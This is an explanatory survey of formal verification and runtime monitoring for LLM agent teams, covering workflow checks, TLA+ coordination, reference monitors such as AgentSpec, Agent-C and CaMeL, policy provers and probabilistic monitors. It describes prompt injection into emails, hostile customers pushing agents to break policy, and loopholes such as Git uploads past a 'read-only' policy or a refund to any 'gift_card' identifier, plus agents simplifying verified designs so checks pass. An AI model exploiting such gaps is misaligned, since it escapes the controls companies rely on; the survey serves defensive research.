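Xavier and colleagues also generated ten random runs of each workflow and checked their rules only on those runs. This check missed one violation that the graph search found, an email draft without the required human review, because none of the random runs took that path. A log without violations shows that one run was acceptable, but it doesn't guarantee that the system would have behaved acceptably if a language model had answered differently.

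AgentVerify, a framework from April 2026, relies mainly on logs. It maps each logged event to a state with three parts: a category, an operation and a resource, such as "tool, write, customer database". It then tests the sequence of states against 23 templates in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. One template requires approval before any high-risk tool call, and another forbids sending an email after deleting something. A third forbids deceptive replies to users, which is easy to write as a formula but needs another component to classify replies as deceptive.

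AgentVerify was correct on 13 of 15 synthetic scenarios (86.67 per cent), and a simpler method that checks each action separately was correct on 12 (80 per cent). A variant that checked the temporal rules while the agent was running scored 6.67 per cent, because most violations spanned more steps than it tracked. Dantas and colleagues place the AgentVerify study among 12 at high risk of bias.

Checking a complete log against a formula is an exact calculation, so unless the software has a bug, the errors must come from the templates or from the mapping of events to states. Even without errors, the method would check only runs that have already happened. To cover all runs, an engineer would have to check a formal model of the orchestrator against the same formulas.

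### Plans that a language model writes during the run

In many systems, there is no workflow graph to check before a request arrives, because a language model writes a new plan for each request. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes such a design. A host agent splits the request into sub-tasks, arranges them in a graph that shows which sub-tasks need the results of others, and assigns each one to an agent or a tool. One request for a laptop might lead to the plan "get quotes, ask for approval, pay", and the next to a plan without the approval step.

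Allegrini and colleagues define 30 properties in temporal logic. Sixteen apply to the host agent and 14 to the life cycle of a sub-task, which moves through states such as "ready", "in progress", "failed" and "completed". For example, AG(request → AF response) means that on every run, every request eventually gets a response. Another property requires that the host agent start a sub-task only when all the sub-tasks it depends on are complete.

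These properties concern the program that carries out the plan, so an engineer could in principle prove them for every plan a language model might write. But they don't restrict what the plan contains. If the language model leaves the approval step out of the plan, the host agent can follow the plan correctly and still pay for something nobody approved.

The properties also rest on two strong assumptions. The first is that a validation module correctly vets every outside agent and tool, including its behaviour, which treats much of the security problem as already solved. The second is that every outside call eventually returns.

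Allegrini and colleagues leave it to future work to derive formal models from real code and check the properties on them. Such a check could expose a conflict among the properties. Suppose the sub-task "get a quote" fails permanently and "place the order" depends on it. The host agent must not start the order because the quote is not complete, but another property requires every sub-task in a plan to start eventually. The host agent also cannot reply to the user until every sub-task has started, so the user never gets a response, although every request is supposed to get one. The designers would have to weaken at least one of these properties.

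Engineers can still verify such plans by checking each one before the system executes it. Xavier and colleagues warn that their guarantee no longer holds if the graph changes during a run, unless the tool checks the new graph. That check would take milliseconds for graphs of the sizes they tested.

Engineers can also restrict the language in which the plan is written. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents a language that describes the message exchanges of a whole team at once. Software then derives each agent's program from this description and ensures that the programs are compatible. A language model that plans during the run only has to write a description that passes the syntax and type checks. This ensures coordination, but a well-typed plan can still leave out approval. Engineers can enforce the approval rule in the payment tool itself, so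 that it applies whatever the plan.

### Agents that act at the same time

A path through a graph is a single sequence of steps, but agents in a team often work at the same time, and their steps can interleave in ways nobody planned.

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to design the coordination for 48 tasks, each involving three to seven agents, from descriptions in plain English. The language model wrote a procedure for each agent in PlusCal, a notation for algorithms that software can translate into the specification language TLA+. Wherever an agent must decide something, such as whether to approve a draft or ask for revisions, the procedure has an "either/or" branch. The model checker TLC explores both branches with every possible timing of the other agents, even if the real agent would almost always choose the same branch.

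TLC checked for deadlocks, for two agents holding the same lock, and for locks or messages left over at the end. On the first attempt, 30 of the 48 designs passed, including 14 of the 16 easiest but only 4 of the 16 hardest. When a design failed, the language model received the counterexample and revised the design. All 48 passed after at most four revisions. The largest had seven agents and 7.7 million states, and TLC checked it in 45 seconds.

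In one common error, a coordinating agent stops after receiving the expected number of messages. Another agent's tool call then fails, so that agent resends its message, but the coordinator has already stopped and can't receive it. A developer who tested the team only with working tools would not see this error.

Xia and colleagues then ran real agents on designs for 15 of the tasks, comparing designs that had passed with designs that had not in 270 runs. With the unverified designs, 31.1 per cent of runs ended in deadlock or in livelock, where agents stay busy without making progress. With the verified designs, 14.1 per cent still did.

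Deadlocks could still occur despite the proof of deadlock freedom, because the agents received their procedures as part of their prompts, and language models don't always follow a prompt. A monitor blocked messages that the design did not provide for, but nothing forced the agents to take their steps in the right order. The formal model covers every decision an agent might make, such as any verdict a reviewer might give, but it does not cover agents that skip a step. TLC also did not check for livelock. A reviewer may have good reasons to reject a draft repeatedly, so requiring every run to end would rule out correct designs.

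Some of the designs passed only because the language model simplified them. It made five of the 29 revisions because TLC ran out of time, not because TLC found an error. In these revisions, it allowed fewer messages to wait in each channel or simplified the rules for retrying after a failure. The proofs are valid for the simplified designs, which may leave out behaviour the task required. In the comparison with real agents, one task with a simplified design showed no benefit from verification, and another showed only a moderate benefit.

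Khan verifies the store that the agents share instead of their procedures. Besides stale generation, Khan defines three other failures in TLA+ and finds a small counterexample for each:

- An agent selects a tool, and someone removes the tool before the agent calls it.
- The system cancels one agent's work but keeps another agent's work that relied on it.
- The system carries out an agent's actions in a different order from the one the agent intended.

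Khan then proves that particular programs prevent these failures. The proofs consist of 274 obligations, which Khan checked with Verus, a verifier for Rust code. They assume a single shared store, not several copies that may disagree, and locks that work as documented. The three storage systems that Khan tested most extensively with real agents prevent only stale generation, and one of them does so only if every operation writes something. Khan verified separate programs against the other failures.

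One of those programs, which stops work based on a plan from continuing after that plan is withdrawn, also ran with language models from three families. It succeeded in all 120 sessions in which a supervising agent withdrew its plan. Without a proof, 120 successes would only be evidence that the failure rate is below about 2.5 per cent.

Preventing stale generation adds overhead, though less than developers might fear. Locking the data while an agent deliberates used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The alternative, letting the agent finish and restarting it if the data have changed, added about 8 per cent overhead on one kind of task and no measurable overhead on the others.

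Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the agent's job. Khan measured how often an agent would have decided differently if it had seen the fresh value, and the results ranged from never, for an agent producing independent work, to always, for one assessing something. Khan also reproduced a failure of this general kind in deer-flow, a released agent application from ByteDance, where one update silently overwrote another.

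### Assuming that each step can succeed

If engineers assume that a language model could return any output, they cannot prove anything about the quality of its work. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the language model can carry out each step, and checks whether the steps fit together. It describes workflows in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Each step has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and postconditions, which should be true afterwards.

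In a purchasing workflow, the postcondition of the step "read the invoice" might be that a record exists with a supplier and an amount. The precondition of the step "approve" might be that the record also contains a delivery date. Verification would fail because no earlier step supplies the date.

The proofs rest on an assumption called LLMExec. Let Π be the situation before step v, and Π′ the situation after it. If Π satisfies the preconditions of v, then

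there exists a Π′ such that Π′ = LLM(v, Π) and Π′ satisfies the postconditions of v.

The words "there exists" make this a weak guarantee. Proving a safety property of a system with nondeterministic choices requires every possible reply to be safe, whereas this guarantee requires only one good reply. Verification therefore shows only that the workflow can succeed. If a workflow has ten steps and each independently succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the workflow succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time, but the proof does not take these probabilities into account.

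A language model also writes the preconditions and postconditions, based on the instructions for each step. After a run, the tool checks the log against these conditions to find the step that went wrong. Lean or ordinary code can evaluate the precise conditions, such as whether a record has the right format. Another language model judges the conditions that are stated only in plain language.

Wang and colleagues tested workflows with five language models on 50 hard programming problems and 100 questions about AI papers. Workflows that passed verification outperformed those that failed by 14.80 per cent on the programming problems and 9.07 per cent on the questions, an average of 11.94 per cent. Verification therefore helps developers choose between workflows, but it doesn't rule out harmful runs.

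### From plain language to a formula

"Deploy approval", an example policy from Xavier and colleagues, shows how easily a specification can differ from what people want. Its formula requires an approval between each deployment of software and the next. A team that deploys first and asks for approval afterwards satisfies this rule. By the published definition, so does a team that deploys once and never asks. The tool has a separate check that does require a human step before any sensitive tool is used.

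Language models make mistakes of this kind too. The score of 24.8 per cent that Dantas and colleagues report for translations comes from *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark that uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A planning problem in PDDL consists of objects, starting facts and a goal. GPT-4o earned that score even though 94.4 per cent of its translations were valid. If the task is to put a red block on a blue one and leave a green block on the table, a translation that omits the green block is valid, and a planner can solve it, but it describes a different task. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025), which used 13,203 examples from the benchmark, therefore scores separately whether a translation follows the syntax, whether a planner can solve it, and whether it is equivalent to the reference answer.

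The *Planetarium* result is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the benchmark covers only three toy domains. Xia and colleagues' work gives some idea of what a 2026 model can do. Claude Opus 4.6 designed whole protocols for up to seven agents, and only 3 of the 29 revisions were due to syntax errors. But its first-attempt pass rate of 62.5 per cent is not comparable with GPT-4o's 24.8 per cent. TLC did not check whether the protocols matched the task descriptions, so a protocol in which every agent stops immediately would pass all its checks.

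Counterexamples help a language model correct a design that violates a specification, but not when the specification is wrong and the design satisfies it. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), which draws on a collection of 205 specifications, notes that some errors get past parsers and type checkers and appear only during verification or detailed expert review.

Specula, which won a 2025 competition run by the TLA+ Foundation, generates specifications from existing code rather than from plain language. This is useful for describing what a program does, but if the code sends a payment before approval, an accurate specification will also put the payment first. Someone still has to state what the program should do, and can test that statement on a few short runs. A run with one deployment and no approval would have exposed the problem with the "Deploy approval" rule.

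## Rules enforced on every action

Xia and colleagues' agents could still deadlock because nothing forced them to follow their verified procedures. Engineers can force agents to obey a rule by putting a separate program between the agents and their tools to check each action before carrying it out. Computer security researchers call this program a reference monitor. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson wrote that a reference monitor must check every action, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse completely.

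The repaired payment step in the purchasing system is a reference monitor for a single rule. Unlike the workflow checks in the previous section, it doesn't need a list of the paths a run could take, because it checks only the actions an agent proposes. *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, a 2024 proposal, applied reference monitoring to language-model agents. Its analyser compares each proposed action with a set of rules and raises an error if the action would break one.

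### Why the proof covers any agent

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove a general theorem about such monitors. Their formal model replaces the language model with a procedure that has no body. Dafny, the program that checks the proof, knows only what type of action the procedure returns, so it has to allow for every action of that type. The proof has two parts:

1. A simple description of the monitor obeys the rule for every possible sequence of proposed actions.
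2. Every step of the real program matches a step of that description, with the same proposed action and a corresponding external effect, and the match preserves the rule.

By induction, the real program obeys the rule on every run, even if the agents choose at random, because the proof covers every sequence their choices could produce. The guarantee is therefore deterministic, and it doesn't require simplifying the agent or estimating a probability. It also holds for a team of agents, as long as the monitor handles their proposals one at a time. Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building language-model workflows.

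The theorem assumes that every external effect passes through the monitor. A bug in the operating system or hardware could break this assumption, so Moon and Varshney recommend running the agent inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. *Tether* (2026) combines a monitor with a sandbox. It includes machine-checked verification of its policy engine and uses fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs, to look for holes in the isolation.

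A monitor can only enforce rules about things it observes, namely the proposed action, its arguments and the recorded state. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness for this reason. Engineers usually have to replace the rule they care about with one that a program can check, and the replacement lets some failures through:

| What a company wants | What a monitor can check | What can still happen |
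|---|---|---|
| The agent never pays a fraudulent invoice | Payments go only to bank accounts on an approved list | A supplier on the list sends an inflated invoice |
| The agent confirms who the customer is | A successful account search comes before any access to orders | The agent searches with details the customer never gave |
| The agent keeps the budget secret | An agent that has opened the budget file cannot email suppliers | It tells another agent, which emails the supplier |

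A monitor can stop a wrong payment by blocking it, but blocking actions can't enforce a liveness property, such as a requirement that an agent eventually place an order.

### AgentSpec's triggers, checks and responses

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing such rules. Each rule names a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is someone other than a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. The software intercepts the agent just before it acts, evaluates the check and carries out the response if the check is true.

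When an action breaks a rule, the system can respond in four ways: stop the agent, ask the user, run a prepared action, or tell the language model which rule it broke and let it choose again. The last is much weaker than stopping the agent because it leaves the decision with the language model.

The researchers wrote rules for three kinds of agent and tested them on existing collections of dangerous tasks:

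| Agent | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 750 risky requests in 25 categories | rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run |
| Controls a household robot | 250 hazardous tasks in ten categories, plus harmless ones | no hazardous task completed; harmless tasks completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent |
| Drives a car | 8 situations in which the car had broken a traffic rule or failed to finish its journey | all runs complied |

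The rules flagged 79 per cent of the programs, but 58 of the unflagged ones did not contain the requested flaw. Excluding those, the rules flagged 91 per cent. They flagged only 3 of 25 programs in a category about side channels, which are indirect ways of leaking information. Checking the rules took about 3 milliseconds for code and 1 millisecond for the robot, whereas the agents' tasks took 10 to 25 seconds.

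The three agents differ in how much a monitor can observe. When the robot is about to pour water, the monitor only has to look up whether the object underneath may get wet, as a houseplant may and a laptop may not. When the code agent proposes a program, the monitor has to predict from the source text what the program will do. One rule checks for programs that contact a website outside an approved list and then print or save what they find. By Rice's theorem, no such check can be right about every program. An engineer can avoid the prediction by moving the monitor to the point where the running program opens a file or sends a request, where the effect is explicit.

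Somebody also has to write the rules. When OpenAI's o1 wrote them from a few examples, the rules caught 87 per cent of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving situations. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the configuration files mentioned in the examples, while others were too broad, such as one that banned pouring altogether. These results are from a 2024 language model, but a newer one would still have to guess what a vague requirement means.

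### Agent-C's solver

AgentSpec's rules mostly concern one moment. Many policies concern order, such as "confirm the customer's identity before opening an order". Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, which checks each tool call against the whole history of the session. In its language, a rule for the purchasing system could be:

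Before(pay(amount = a), True, approve(amount = b), a == b)

This means that before any payment of a, there must have been an approval of an equal amount b. ("True" means that the rule applies to every payment.) Agent-C enforces it in these steps:

1. The language model writes a tool call, such as pay(amount = 900).
2. Agent-C looks up any stored facts that the rules mention, such as who owns an order.
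3. It adds the call to the log of earlier calls and translates the log and the rules into a logical formula.
4. A constraint solver called Z3 determines whether any continuation of this log would satisfy the rules.
5. If one would, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the language model generate another.
6. After a set number of failures, Agent-C records an error and does not act.

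Suppose the log contains only approve(amount = 100). A payment of 900 needs an earlier approval of 900, and no later action can supply it, so Agent-C rejects the call. It accepts a payment of 100, but it would also accept a second payment of 100 on the same approval, which the rule's author probably did not intend.

When the language model's weights are public, Agent-C can interrupt the model as it generates text and rewind to the last acceptable part. Providers of closed models do not expose the probabilities this requires, so with those models Agent-C waits for a complete call and prompts again if the call is rejected. Both versions are sound because a call goes ahead only if the solver, Z3, reports that the formula can be satisfied. If Z3 times out, Agent-C may block a harmless action, but it does not let a forbidden one through.

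The guarantee is weaker for rules about the future. The rule "Every opened file must later be closed" can still be satisfied as long as the session continues. If the language model ends the session with a file open, Agent-C marks the ending as an error but can't close the file. Kamath and colleagues' theorem about complete sessions covers only those that end without this error.

The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an online shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to satisfy the customer and follow a written policy. The researchers ran 115 retail and 50 airline tasks three times each, with and without Agent-C. In the table, a safe success is a run that completed the task and followed every rule.

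| Language model | Domain | Runs that followed the rules without Agent-C | Safe successes without Agent-C | Safe successes with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | retail | 23.5% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
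| Qwen3-8B | airline | 34.7% | 12.0% | 39.3% |

Every run with Agent-C followed the rules, as the theorem predicts, so this result mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The increase in safe successes is more informative, because a monitor could easily have stopped agents from finishing anything. In 17 additional retail scenarios, a hostile customer tried to get the agent to break the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful goal in 29 per cent of these runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

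Protection made runs slower. With Qwen3-32B, a task took an average of 333 seconds without restrictions, 409 with AgentSpec and 480 with Agent-C. In the airline domain, the same model had slightly more safe successes with AgentSpec than with Agent-C (38.7 against 35.8 per cent), although only 79 per cent of the AgentSpec runs followed the rules.

The rules can still be wrong. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account, but the published formula accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". Unless the refund tool or another rule checks who owns the card, Agent-C would approve a refund to a stranger's gift card.

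Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the stored data, a limitation that matters more for teams of agents. If another agent changes the ledger between Agent-C's check and the payment, the purchasing system's original failure recurs. To extend the guarantee to several agents, engineers would have to record all the agents' calls in one log and make each check and its action an indivisible step.

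### CaMeL's two language models

An agent that reads emails or web pages may find instructions in them. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides text such as "send the money to this account instead" in a document, and the language model obeys it as if it came from the user. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits the damage by separating the user's instructions from everything else. If a user asks an agent to pay the latest invoice from a supplier, CaMeL proceeds as follows:

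1. One language model sees the user's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and the account number, and pays.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When it needs information from the email, it passes the text to a second language model, which can return values but has no access to tools.
3. The interpreter attaches a label to each value that records where it came from and who may see it. A value calculated from several others inherits the restrictions on all of them.
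4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. For example, a payment may require an account number from the company's own records.

The injected text can corrupt the values that the second language model returns, but it can't add a step to the program, because the first language model never sees the text. If the second model returns the attacker's account number, the label shows that the number came from an email, and the interpreter blocks the payment.

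*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with an ordinary sandbox. If the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still send out confidential data in a plausible-looking message. CaMeL can allow the email tool but block that message because of where its contents came from.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that also includes prompt injections. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent. The guarantee covers how data flows but doesn't ensure that the data is accurate. For example, if the policy lets amounts come from emails and an approved supplier inflates an invoice, the program pays the inflated amount.

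The first language model writes its program in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that even this subset has features that make programs hard to analyse before they run. For instance, an error raised while the program handles secret data can change which steps run next and so reveal something about the data. The paper recommends a stricter language that would let a tool check information flow before the program starts.

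Christian Kästner of Carnegie Mellon University and his co-authors (2026) observe that information-flow rules and rules about the order of actions can provide guarantees that safeguards based on language models cannot, but often require people to annotate a great deal by hand. They propose starting with an established hazard analysis method, so that engineers know which rules they need before they write any.

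### Checking a change of permissions

Agents that work for days often need permissions that nobody foresaw. A person who has to approve many small changes to a long policy may miss one that permits far more than intended. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) describes a policy prover that determines what a policy permits. The prover is part of OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software for agents. According to NVIDIA, a supervisor outside the agent's own workload enforces the policy by checking each outgoing request. It can, for example, allow reading through an interface while blocking writing.

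A constraint solver can compare two policies without listing every request. Suppose the current policy lets the purchasing agent read anything on a supplier's server, and someone proposes to let it submit quote requests too. For a request r, the two policies are:

- Old(r): server = supplier and method = read
- New(r): server = supplier and (method = read or (method = write and the path starts with "/quotes"))

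The query is whether any request satisfies

New(r) and not Old(r)

The solver returns an example of a newly allowed request, such as a write to "/quotes/17". A person can then decide whether to allow that kind of request. If the proposal had instead limited reading to paths that start with "/quotes", the solver would have found no newly allowed requests, and software could have accepted the change automatically. This result covers infinitely many possible paths, which no set of test requests could do.

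The formula must describe everything that affects what a request can do. For example, a policy might allow an agent only to read through a code-hosting site's web interface. The version-control program Git connects to the same site through its own protocol. If the sandbox lets Git connect and the agent's access token permits changes, the agent can upload code despite the "read-only" policy. The formula therefore has to include what each credential and installed program can do. If it omits some of what Git can do, the prover's answer can be correct for the formal model but wrong for the sandbox.

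Whether a solver can always answer such queries depends on the policy language. In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, Raman (2026) gives as one reason for adopting Cedar that comparing two of its policies is decidable. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a checker for a more flexible language that returns "Inconclusive" when a possible problem depends on a function it cannot interpret. The checker also searches only to a depth the user sets, so it may report no problems while leaving deeper cases unexamined.

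Amazon's cloud division, AWS, now offers a similar service, Greenlight, as a preview. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, reports that Greenlight blocks all tools and network destinations by default. A language model drafts rules from a company's documents, and automated reasoning flags conflicting rules and ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Before staff approve a rule, they can see which recorded tool calls it would have blocked. AWS plans to add support for multi-agent systems.

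### What agents do after a rejection

A monitor is useful only if agents can still finish their work. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 2,970 runs on the same two domains of τ-bench, using two smaller language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. It compared an agent that acts directly with two designs in which a verifier can reject an action and explain why. In one of these designs, the verifier's prompt also includes the company's rules.

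Afterwards, a script searched the logs for violations, such as acting before confirming the customer's identity or using made-up identifiers. The safe success rate is the share of all runs that completed the task without any violation.

| Language model | Domain | Completed without a verifier | Of all runs, completed safely | Completed with a verifier that had the rules | Of all runs, completed safely |
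|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The highest safe success rate in any setting was 5.3 per cent, for GLM-4-9B in the airline domain with the verifier that lacked the rules. Yet the verifier intercepted 94.1 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant proposals in the retail domain. After a rejection, the agents rarely found a permitted way to continue, and many stalled until they ran out of turns. The designs with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, which is part of what Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax.

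The table does not show that blocking made the agents fail, because without a verifier they completed about as many tasks and even fewer of them safely. The verifier was also not a reference monitor, because it was a language model and let an action through after rejecting three attempts in a row. This fallback occurred in only 28 runs, so it explains little of the result. With the rules in the verifier's prompt, GPT-OSS-20B completed about 72 of 345 retail runs unsafely. Nearly all of those runs must contain a violation that the verifier failed to stop, so the 94.1 per cent figure apparently leaves out many violations that the script found.

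Most of GPT-OSS-20B's retail violations involved made-up identifiers, and a verifier that only reads text has difficulty determining where an identifier came from. Sah and colleagues recommend a program that rejects any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. CaMeL's labels also record where data came from.

Agent-C's results on these domains look far better, and model size does not explain the difference. With Agent-C, Qwen3-8B had a safe success rate of 42.1 per cent in the retail domain, although it is smaller than either of Sah and colleagues' models. But the two studies define violations differently. Agent-C's published identity rule requires a successful search for the customer's account, with a result that matches the owner of the order. It does not require the customer to have supplied the details used in the search, so a run could pass in one study and fail in the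 other. The studies also used different language models to simulate customers. Kamath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Sah and colleagues used a much smaller model.

Part of Agent-C's gain also comes from how runs were scored. A run that broke a rule could not count as a success, so each violation that Agent-C blocked gave the agent another chance to succeed. This still benefits a company that needs agents to follow the rules and complete the task, but it does not mean that the agents became better at the tasks themselves. Newer language models may recover from rejections more often than any of those tested. In both studies, one agent served one customer at a time, so neither study measured what happens to a team when a rejected action delays the agents that depend on it.

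## Estimating the probability that running agents fail

A monitor can guarantee that no payment goes to an unlisted account, but not that an approving agent recognizes a forged invoice. If the formal model lets the agent approve anything, failure is possible in the model whether the real agent is careful or careless. A company choosing between two such agents would rather know how often each one fails, for example that one approves 1 forged invoice in 2,000 and the other 1 in 20.

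Koohestani wants engineers to ask how probable a failure is within a given time or budget. Language models choose at random, and small differences grow when each step builds on the last, so a long workflow has too many possible runs to examine. A program that monitors a run in progress avoids this state explosion because it follows only that run. Agents also work in changing surroundings and adapt to experience, so a proof from before deployment may no longer apply afterwards.

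Estimating probabilities can also let a monitor act earlier. A rule against collisions gives a monitor no reason to act until a collision is imminent, as Wang, Poskitt and colleagues point out in *ProbGuard* (2026). In their household example, a robot puts water on the stove and then goes to the front door for a parcel. It must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The robot breaks no rule during those ten minutes, but the risk keeps rising. A monitor that can estimate this risk can call the robot back before the time is up.

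### A chain with four states

The simplest formal model for such estimates is a Markov chain. It has a finite set of states and, for each pair of states s and s′, a probability P(s, s′) of moving from s to s′ in one step. For each state s, the probabilities P(s, s′) over all s′, including s itself, add up to 1. They depend only on the current state and not on how the system got there, an assumption known as the Markov property.

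Suppose an agent behaves as follows:

| Current state | Next: working | Next: risky | Next: unsafe | Next: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| working | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.06 |
| risky | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

An agent that becomes unsafe or finishes stays that way. Let w be the probability of ever becoming unsafe from "working", and r the same probability from "risky". Each is an average over the possible next states:

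- w = 0.90w + 0.04r
- r = 0.5w + 0.1

The first equation gives w = 0.4r. Substituting this into the second gives r = 0.2r + 0.1, so r = 0.125 and w = 0.05. The agent becomes unsafe with probability 5 per cent if it is working and 12.5 per cent if it is in the risky state.

These figures are for one task. If the agent carries out 100 independent tasks, the probability that at least one becomes unsafe is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent.

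Probabilistic model checking automates this calculation for much larger chains. The user writes a formula such as P≤0.05 [F unsafe], which means "the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most 0.05", and a program such as PRISM or Storm solves the equations.

A Markov decision process, the kind of formal model behind ACAS X, adds a choice of actions to a Markov chain. Suppose the agent in the risky state can also ask a person for help, which always returns it to "working". The probability that it becomes unsafe is 0 if it always asks and 5 per cent if it never asks. The model checker reports this range because the process does not specify how often the agent asks. Once a rule fixes the action in every state, the process becomes a Markov chain again.

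### Learning while the agent works

AgentGuard builds a Markov decision process from the agent's behaviour. Developers list the states and actions in a configuration file and add a line of code that logs each step. The tool counts how often each action leads to each state, updates the probabilities, and periodically runs Storm to recalculate the answers to the developers' questions. It can raise an alert or trigger an automatic response when a probability crosses a limit.

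Koohestani demonstrates this on RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs. Its states include "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". A manager could step in when the probability of success is low, and could take a high expected number of steps as a sign that the agent is stuck in a loop.

AgentGuard predicts success too optimistically because it uses Storm to compute the maximum probability of success, which assumes that the agent always chooses the best action. In Koohestani's example, RepairAgent follows up a hypothesis by searching the code 75 per cent of the time and by looking for similar function calls 25 per cent of the time. If these led to a fix with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8, the maximum would be 0.8, but RepairAgent would succeed only half the time. To predict what this agent will do, AgentGuard would have to account for how often the agent makes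 each choice.

Continuous learning helps when behaviour changes, but simple counting reacts slowly. Suppose the agent has moved from "working" to "risky" in 4 per cent of 1,000 steps, and an update raises the true rate to 20 per cent. After 100 more steps, the estimate from all 1,100 steps is only about 5.5 per cent. Koohestani suggests using learning algorithms designed for changing environments. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and the paper does not measure how accurate its predictions are.

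### ProbGuard's early warnings

ProbGuard, which its developers first called Pro2Guard, learns a Markov chain before deployment and then leaves it unchanged. For the household robot, it works like this:

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no conditions that matter for safety: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination of answers is a state.
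2. The developers run the robot many times and record the sequence of states.
3. ProbGuard counts the transitions. For example, 31 of 184 steps from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to "stove on, robot in kitchen", a probability of about 17 per cent. It also adds 1 to the count of every transition that is physically possible, so that an event missing from the records does not get a probability of zero.
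4. PRISM calculates the probability of staying safe from each state.
5. During a task, ProbGuard looks up this probability. If it is below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the robot or adds a warning to the language model's prompt.

With a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard would let the agent in the four-state example continue in the working state, where it stays safe with probability 0.95, but would intervene in the risky state, where that probability is 0.875. With a threshold of 0.96, it would intervene before the agent had done anything.

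The developers estimate the chain from a sample of runs, so they need to know how far off it may be. A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee has the form

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where p is the true probability of staying safe, p̂ is the estimate, ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of a misleading sample. Wang and colleagues derive it in three steps, for a chain with n states:

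1. Collect enough observations of each state that, with probability at least 1 − δ/n, all its transition probabilities are within ε/B of the truth.
2. The chance that this fails for any of the n states is then at most δ.
3. An error of ε/B in the transition probabilities changes the final answer by at most B times as much, which is ε.

The factor B, called the conditioning number, measures how much small errors can grow. It can be very large for agents that rarely change state. Suppose the four-state agent moved a hundred times more slowly, so that from "working" it becomes risky with probability 0.0004 and finishes with probability 0.0006. Its risk of ever becoming unsafe is still 5 per cent. But if the true probabilities are 0.0008 and 0.0002, the risk is 13.3 per cent, so an error of 0.0004 in each probability leads to an error of about 0.083 in the risk, roughly 200 times as large.

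The number of observations needed increases with the square of B. Wang and colleagues calculate that the household chains need between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs for an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. B reaches 10 to 100 million for cars, which stay in the same abstract state in more than 99.9 per cent of steps. For driving, Wang and colleagues therefore use a weaker guarantee that covers only the property being monitored and needs 185 to 1,016 runs.

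They recorded 30 runs per household task or driving scenario, which they acknowledge is too few for either guarantee. By Hoeffding's inequality, 30 runs are enough to estimate even a single failure rate only to within about 0.25 with 95 per cent confidence. The permitted error of 0.1 is also large, since the true risk could be 15 per cent when the estimate is 5 per cent.

The monitor can still be useful without a guarantee. Wang and colleagues tested it on household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024:

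| Response to a low probability of staying safe | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
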